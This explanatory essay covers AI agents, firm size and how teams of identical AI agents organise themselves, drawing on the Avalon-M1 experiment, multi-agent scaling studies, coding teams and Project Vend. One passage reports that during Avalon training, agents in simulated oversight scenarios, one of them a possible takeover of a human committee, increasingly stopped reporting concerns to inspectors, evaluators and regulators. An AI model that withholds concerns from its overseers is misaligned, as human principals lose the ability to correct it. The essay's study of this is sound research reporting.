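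Free copying seems to favor Goldfarb's side of this exchange, because giving cafés general knowledge is easier than collecting local knowledge at headquarters. Anyone who rents a model gets much of the general expertise that headquarters used to provide, but headquarters has to gather local facts from each café and constantly update them.

Access could still become a bottleneck. Goldfarb expects transformative AI to spread as quickly as generative AI, which had reached 40% of American adults under 65 by late 2024. But the argument depends on competition between developers and on regulation that allows open models. If one company controlled the best model and kept it for its own businesses, everyone else's α would stay low.

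Goldfarb also notes that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still choose what to sell and at what price. Such a market may have many firms and still depend on one platform, whose owner can change the rules for all of them.

In the slides for their workshop talk, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) grant that AI may strengthen local managers as much as the center, but reply that single agents have begun to outperform complicated groups of agents. That is evidence about how to build a software system. It has little bearing on who should own a café, because a thousand independent owners could each use a single agent.

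Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as a sign of centralization, because one person would control so much. Goldfarb sees it as possible evidence of decentralization, because one person could compete with a large corporation. Both interpretations could be right, because a thousand such companies would make an industry less concentrated than it is now, while each founder would have complete authority over a business that once needed many managers.

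### How large could a firm of copies grow?

Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop through which AI agents could make firms larger. Agents produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every copy in the firm gets the improvement. A firm with more agents would then learn faster and have lower costs, which would help it grow further. In human firms, people pass such lessons on one at a time.

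The second is expansion into new industries. A firm normally stays in a few lines of business because each needs different skills, and keeping many skills in one firm is expensive. If a single model has most of the skills and coordination gets cheaper, a repair firm might also sell insurance. Hadfield and Koh discuss a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split as these costs change, and the economy can shift suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. Steady progress in AI could therefore have little effect on market structure for years and then a large effect.

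Large firms don't necessarily have market power, as Hadfield and Koh point out, and market power doesn't always harm consumers. A company that operates in twenty industries might face strong competitors in each. New products could also create markets that no existing firm dominates.

In Coase's theory, a firm's size depends on the cost of coordinating inside it compared with the cost of dealing with outsiders. AI may reduce both, so cheaper coordination would not necessarily lead to larger firms. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to search for products and compare prices for people, which would also make it cheaper to buy from another firm.

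Conflicting aims may determine which cost falls further. Copies that work for one firm can share everything they have seen, but copies that work for competing repair firms can't safely share their customer lists or lowest prices, even though they have the same weights and could read each other's files in seconds. If the firms merged, their copies would no longer have a reason to keep secrets from each other. The merged firm could then let each branch's copy make its own decisions, since all the copies could read the same reports.

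## What structures do groups of identical AI agents form, and which work?

In theory, copies with a common goal could share their reports and work without a boss. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which the company General Reasoning published in November, describes an experiment that shows what copies do when a developer trains them to work as a team.

One copy of the model acts as chief executive (CEO) and can hire up to eight others as specialists. All the copies have the same weights, so they differ only in their contexts. The CEO gives each specialist a job title, a role description and a set of tools, and the specialist's context then fills with its own work. The agents share files, post in channels and send each other private messages. Any agent can also read another's trace, the full record of what that agent has read and written.

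The researchers trained the model in 147 environments, which included rebuilding software in another programming language, betting on sports and writing research reports. Every agent in a team received the same reward, based on what the whole team achieved, and the researchers didn't try to measure each agent's contribution. Each run had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without a limit, a slow agent working alone could have earned as much as a fast team, so the model would have had little reason to learn to work in parallel.

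The set-up favored some structures. The researchers put a CEO in charge of every team and penalized teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. The experiment therefore shows what copies build under a CEO, but not whether they would choose to have one, or even to work as a team.

### A lead who keeps building

Early in training, every specialist in a typical team reported directly to the CEO. CEOs later began to hire lead engineers. In 15 environments where teams built software, leads made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11% by the end of training at step 200, or slightly less than one lead in a team with eight specialists. The share also rose from about 2% to 8.2% on EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering tasks used only for testing.

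The lead became the team's hub. In software teams with at least three specialists, each specialist read the lead's trace 15 times as often as a peer's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often. The CEO looked at the lead's trace 25 times as often as at another specialist's, and inspected the other specialists 89% less than CEOs did in teams without a lead.

Avalon's leads did more of the building than anyone else, whereas a person in this position might do little except answer questions and attend meetings. The leads made twice as many production tool calls (actions that advance the task itself) as other specialists, and coordination took up 6.5% of their calls, compared with 31% for the rest. In one run, where a team had to write a chess engine, the lead reported to the CEO that 1,150 of 1,270 tests now passed, then listed the remaining kinds of failure and which teammate was working on each.

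Zarov and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, where one programmer's work is the reference for everyone else. The teams also moved toward this arrangement in their opening plans. The share of plans that gave each agent its own component to write fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

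Teams doing other kinds of work changed differently. In business simulations, the share of hires in risk-management roles rose by 5.8 percentage points. In deep research tasks, the share of researchers fell by 10.9 points and the share of verifiers rose by 6.4.

### Why consult a copy that knows no more?

Garicano's solvers are useful because they know things that workers don't. A lead engineer in an Avalon team has no more expertise than the other agents, but it has more of the relevant context. It has written much of the program, so its trace contains the design decisions and failed attempts behind the code. If a specialist has to add an unusual castling rule to the chess engine, any copy knows the rule, but the lead also knows how this program stores the board.

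Garicano's solvers also have to give up production, because every question takes some of their time. An Avalon specialist that reads the lead's trace uses its own time and context, so the lead can keep building. This probably explains how the busiest builder could also be the agent that everyone consulted.

Bolton and Dewatripont's theory fits these teams best, since it predicts that one agent will become a hub for the others' information. Radner's theory, in which managers condense information for the level above, fits only in part. The leads took in about five times as much text from teammates as they passed up to the CEO, and the CEO read the lead's trace instead of everyone's. But unlike Radner's managers, the leads didn't mainly condense reports.

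The model may also have been imitating people. It learned from text about human companies, which have lead engineers, and Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this could have shaped the roles. Imitation could explain why the model tried the lead role rather than another, but it doesn't easily explain by itself why leads stayed rare for 80 training steps and then became common.

The penalty for hiring too few specialists might also have encouraged teams to have one agent write the program and the others check it. This is a sensible solution if one agent can write a program better than eight, but the CEO loses reward by leaving posts empty. Zarov and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical teams with and without a lead, so we can't tell from the experiment whether leads improved the results.

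### How coordination grows with the team

Zarov and colleagues compare two formulas for the share of a team's working time that goes to coordination. Let n be the number of agents, including the CEO, and let c be the share of an agent's time that each link to another agent takes up. (This c is unrelated to the learning cost.)

In a fully connected team, every agent has n − 1 links, so the share is

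c(n − 1).

A tree has only n − 1 links in total. Each link takes up time at both ends, which makes 2c(n − 1) for the whole team, so the average share is

2c(n − 1)/n.

The full-network formula keeps rising as the team grows, while the tree formula levels off just below 2c.

In 12,852 runs of long software and betting tasks, coordination took 12% of working time when the CEO could hire one specialist, 27% when it could hire four and 30% when it could hire eight. The next table uses the actual size of each team, because CEOs didn't always fill every post. The figures for the full network follow from the fitted value of c.

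| Agents, including the CEO | Measured share | Tree (c = 0.162) | Full network (c = 0.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

The tree formula explains 88% of the variation between team sizes. The full-network formula does worse than predicting the same average for every size.

However, this doesn't prove that teams communicated through a chain of command. The tree formula counts only links, so it gives the same result for a team with a lead as for one where everybody reports to the CEO. The result also depends on counting all use of the shared archive as coordination. Without it, the average share drops from 21.3% to 12.5%, the tree formula fits worse, and the full-network formula fits better.

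Most coordination did not go through the CEO either. Specialists spent between 0.9% and 3.1% of their time dealing with the CEO. In the larger teams, the share of time they spent dealing with one another rose from 4.7% to about 11.7% by the end of training.

Private messages and public records also followed different patterns. When the number of specialists doubled, the number of pairs exchanging private messages roughly doubled, as it would in a star network. The number of times agents read each other's public traces rose about 3.7-fold, close to the fourfold rise expected if everyone watched everyone else. A chart of who messages whom would therefore miss much of the attention agents paid to each other's work.

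Teams that spent a moderate share of their time coordinating scored best. For teams that could hire two to four specialists, the best share was 5% to 15%, and for larger teams it was 15% to 20%. Teams that hardly coordinated or spent more than 40% of their time on it scored below average. The differences are small, and hard tasks might both lower scores and require more coordination.

Larger teams wrote more code, but not in proportion to their size. Doubling the specialists raised the number of lines by about 58% on open-ended tasks and 24% on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work. The calculation also leaves out the CEO's contribution, which makes the return on extra specialists look lower than it is.

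### More checking inside the team, less reporting outside it

The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. Reviewing roles, mostly verifiers, rose from 13% to 26% of hires. Identical copies often share blind spots, but a copy can still catch an error by recalculating a result instead of just rereading it. In one task, a verifier recomputed all 30 test cases for an optical component and found that the reported design failed every optical requirement. The designer then found a bug in its own program.

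Some reviews were wrong. In a chemistry task, a reviewer told a colleague that a ring of four carbon atoms had only three, and the colleague had to correct the reviewer. More reviewing doesn't necessarily improve the work, and the study didn't test how the same teams would have done without reviews.

Agents reviewed each other more but reported fewer problems to people. Zarov and colleagues ran three simulated scenarios 30 times each at ten points in training. In one, a group of agents could take control from a committee of humans. No group did, but the share of runs in which an agent reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% to 7% or less.

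In a cyberattack scenario, agents kept refusing to take part, but reports to the evaluation team fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, the share of agents that alerted the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then partly recovered.

The researchers suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. The result matters to a principal who keeps a veto over a team of copies, because the veto is of little use if the team recognizes a problem but discusses it only internally.

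### Does a team do better than one agent?

Zarov and colleagues compared teams against a single copy of the same trained model. To separate the effect of organization from the effect of extra computing, they added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy chose the best answer. The table shows scores on six of their benchmarks.

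| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, extra thinking | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
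| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| EdgeBench (long research and engineering) | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% | — | — |

The eight-hire team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. It also wrote four to eight times as many tokens on most benchmarks. Where the team won and the researchers also tested a single agent with extra thinking, that agent recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately came within a percentage point of the team on average. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from more computing, regardless of how the agents are organized.

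The team's clearest advantage was speed, the benefit that Radner's theory predicts. Using fixed rates for reading and writing, the researchers calculated that one agent with extra thinking took about three times as long as the team. On the mathematical proofs, it needed 132 minutes per problem, compared with 48 for the team. The separate agents took almost twice as long as the team on average, because the system had to wait for the slowest one to finish and then for a copy to read all eight attempts.

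The best arrangement depended on the task. In web research, one successful search out of eight is enough if the selector can recognize it, so separate agents did best. JobBench tasks require agents to divide work and then combine the parts, which favored the team.

On EdgeBench, teams started slowly because they had to hire and plan. Teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed slightly ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test. The team with eight hires finished just behind the single agent.

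Large teams did no better on software tasks, although these were the tasks where lead engineers appeared. Some of the differences are tiny. On the software repair test, which has only 51 tasks, the eight-hire team solved 12 and the single agent solved 14. But the results fit the idea that a good software team ends up close to one agent with helpers, because the parts of a program depend so much on each other.

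Putting copies of a model in a team doesn't by itself improve performance. Zarov and colleagues gave two other models the same tools and CEO arrangement, and each scored worse as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, came from the same base model as Avalon. These models may have struggled with the unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation.

Training could also have tilted the comparison the other way, in favor of teams, because about 90% of Avalon's training tokens came from teams. The researchers couldn't afford to train a second model only to work alone. Such a model might have performed better than Avalon's single agent.

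### Different structures with the same computing

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a larger group couldn't score higher just by using more tokens.

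The structures were a single agent and four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work alone, and the system combines their answers.
- Centralized agents work through a coordinating agent.
- Decentralized agents communicate directly with one another.
- Hybrid groups have a coordinating agent and direct communication.

On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, a centralized group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40% would rise to about 72%. On web browsing, a decentralized group scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of group scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

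With a fixed budget, each extra agent leaves less computing for the others, and messages use some of what remains. Agents in a group also lack the full history that a single agent has in its context, and know only what others have told them. These losses are worth accepting when a task divides into independent parts. In a sequential plan, the agents have little to do in parallel, and a detail missing from a message can make all the later steps wrong.

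A coordinating agent did help contain mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold as they spread through groups of independent agents and 4.4-fold in centralized groups, where the coordinator checked results before combining them. The comparison supports having an agent check results, but it doesn't show that this agent needs authority over the others' work.

The benefit of a group also shrank as the single agent improved. Once one agent scored above about 45%, adding more agents tended to reduce performance, though this threshold is an average for these tests and individual cases can differ. On one research benchmark, Avalon's single agent scored 50.5% and its eight-hire team scored 57.4%. But a single agent that used as many tokens as the team, with the extra spent on thinking, scored 56.0%, which reduced the team's lead to 1.4 percentage points.

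In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a similarly small gain for a much stronger agent. The model scored 83.73% on a web research test with one agent and 86.57% with several. These figures alone don't separate the benefit of organization from that of any extra computing.

The statistical model that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is more useful for choosing between structures, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting. An engineer could use it to decide whether to try a group, but not to predict how well the group will do.

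### How many agents are too many?

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as software teams grew. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work.

Eight isn't necessarily the best size, however, because total computing can rise even while use per agent falls. Suppose a project takes 64 units of computing, and n agents use another n² units to coordinate. Use per agent is then 64/n + n, which is lowest at eight agents. But the total rises from 65 units with one agent to 128 with eight and 320 with 16. Using eight agents instead of one is worthwhile only if finishing sooner, or producing something better, justifies about twice the computing. In the actual tests, the total also kept rising beyond the group size with the lowest use per agent.

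### Sharing a forum or working alone

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as working together well when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals when nobody has settled who is in charge.

*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of the report on Anthropic's experiments, describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own computer, and all could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents that worked separately found 21 using about 6.5 million.

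The gap is mostly due to the forum agents searching far more code, rather than to efficient coordination. About half of the flaws they found were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw found.

Still, only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The forum agents chose where to look and began to specialize, while the separate agents searched their assigned areas more systematically. A security team could therefore gain from using both methods. The test suggests that copies can divide up a search without a manager, at least when one agent's find doesn't interfere with another's.

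Anthropic also tested groups in which each agent had only some of the facts needed for a decision. According to 冷眸, even the best groups were right only about 85% of the time, less than a single agent with all the facts could achieve. The gap is close to a direct measure of how much accuracy groups lose when context is divided, because the agents had enough expertise to decide well but failed to combine their facts.

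### Coding teams with and without planners

Companies have also published accounts of much larger projects. The accounts show what teams of agents can build, but usually not what a different structure would have achieved with the same model and budget.

In Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reports trying several structures on large software projects. At first, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Each agent locked the file before changing it so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three.

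Cursor then removed the locks and made an agent's change fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and didn't take responsibility for whole features. Identical copies with a common goal can thus each leave the hard part to someone else, as members of a committee can.

The version that worked had separate roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed a task without communicating with other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the system had coordinated hundreds of agents. They wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in nearly a week.

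This is good evidence that a planner can help, but Cursor changed other things too. Workers no longer had to coordinate with each other, every cycle started fresh, and the company put a lot of work into the agents' instructions, which Lin considers more important than the models or the surrounding software. Cursor also chose different models for different roles, so the final system wasn't a group of identical copies. Any of these changes might have contributed as much as the planners did.

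More hierarchy didn't always help. Cursor had added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but removed it because it became a bottleneck. An integrator has to handle every finished piece of work, while a planner only decides once what a worker should do. The workers could also already resolve those conflicts themselves.

Sixteen Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The result could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

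These agents claimed jobs from a shared list with locks, the same basic method that had failed at Cursor. Zarov and colleagues note that Carlini's team had trouble when all the agents tried to fix the same bug. Sixteen agents can each fix a different fault while a compiler has many unrelated ones, but when a single fault blocks everything, there is only one job, and neither locks nor a manager can split it into sixteen.

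The projects at Cursor and Anthropic differed in their tasks, models, instructions and number of agents, so they can't show that planners are better than shared lists in general. A compiler also has an unusually clear outside test, which is whether the programs it builds work, and this may have let Carlini's agents do without someone to set their goals.

### A manager who shares the shopkeeper's weaknesses

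Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put one copy of a model in charge of another in a real business. An AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices. After it lost money in the first phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it a manager called Seymour Cash, which used the same model. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

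Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and its manager were both ready to agree. Another employee then pointed out that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes some of the manager's failures to blind spots the manager shared with Claudius. The manager had the same weights as Claudius and no new facts, so its approval added little independent judgment.

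Two other changes appear to have worked better. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which brought outside facts into each decision. Anthropic also gave the design and sale of custom clothing to a separate agent with special tools and a clear job, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

The shops started to make money, but Anthropic had also upgraded the model, improved its instructions and given it better tools. The company suspects that profits may have come despite the manager. Because the changes overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much the manager helped or hurt.

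Andon Labs kept using a hierarchy in later businesses. In June, Fortune (2026) described a lead agent in charge of others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. This structure divides the work by function instead of placing one shopkeeper above another. But without a similar business run by one agent for comparison, the company's continued use of a hierarchy isn't evidence that it works better than a single agent.

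### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

Very large groups don't settle on a single structure either. Zarov and colleagues describe tests from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 system card in which a hundred agents had only messaging tools. On a task to write mathematics in a form the proof checker Lean could verify, about a dozen agents became sub-leads between the main lead and the rest. On a task to build a knowledge base, agents running the same model stayed in a flat group.

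This comparison helps separate the effect of the task from that of the model's weights. The copies formed different structures without further training, so a preference for hierarchy can't be a fixed property of the model. Anthropic also found that scores on 24-hour tasks rose as it increased team size from one agent to a hundred, though by less with each addition. Larger teams could do more computing in those 24 hours, so the rise isn't purely an effect of structure.

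OpenAI used a far larger group to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and they could message each other. People did some of the top-level coordination. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group would work on, moved agents between problems and used its Codex agent to carry ideas between groups.

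The proof shows that a group of this size can produce a major result, but not which part of the organization mattered, because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent. In *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, the investor Virani (2026) says the run lasted 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same computing.
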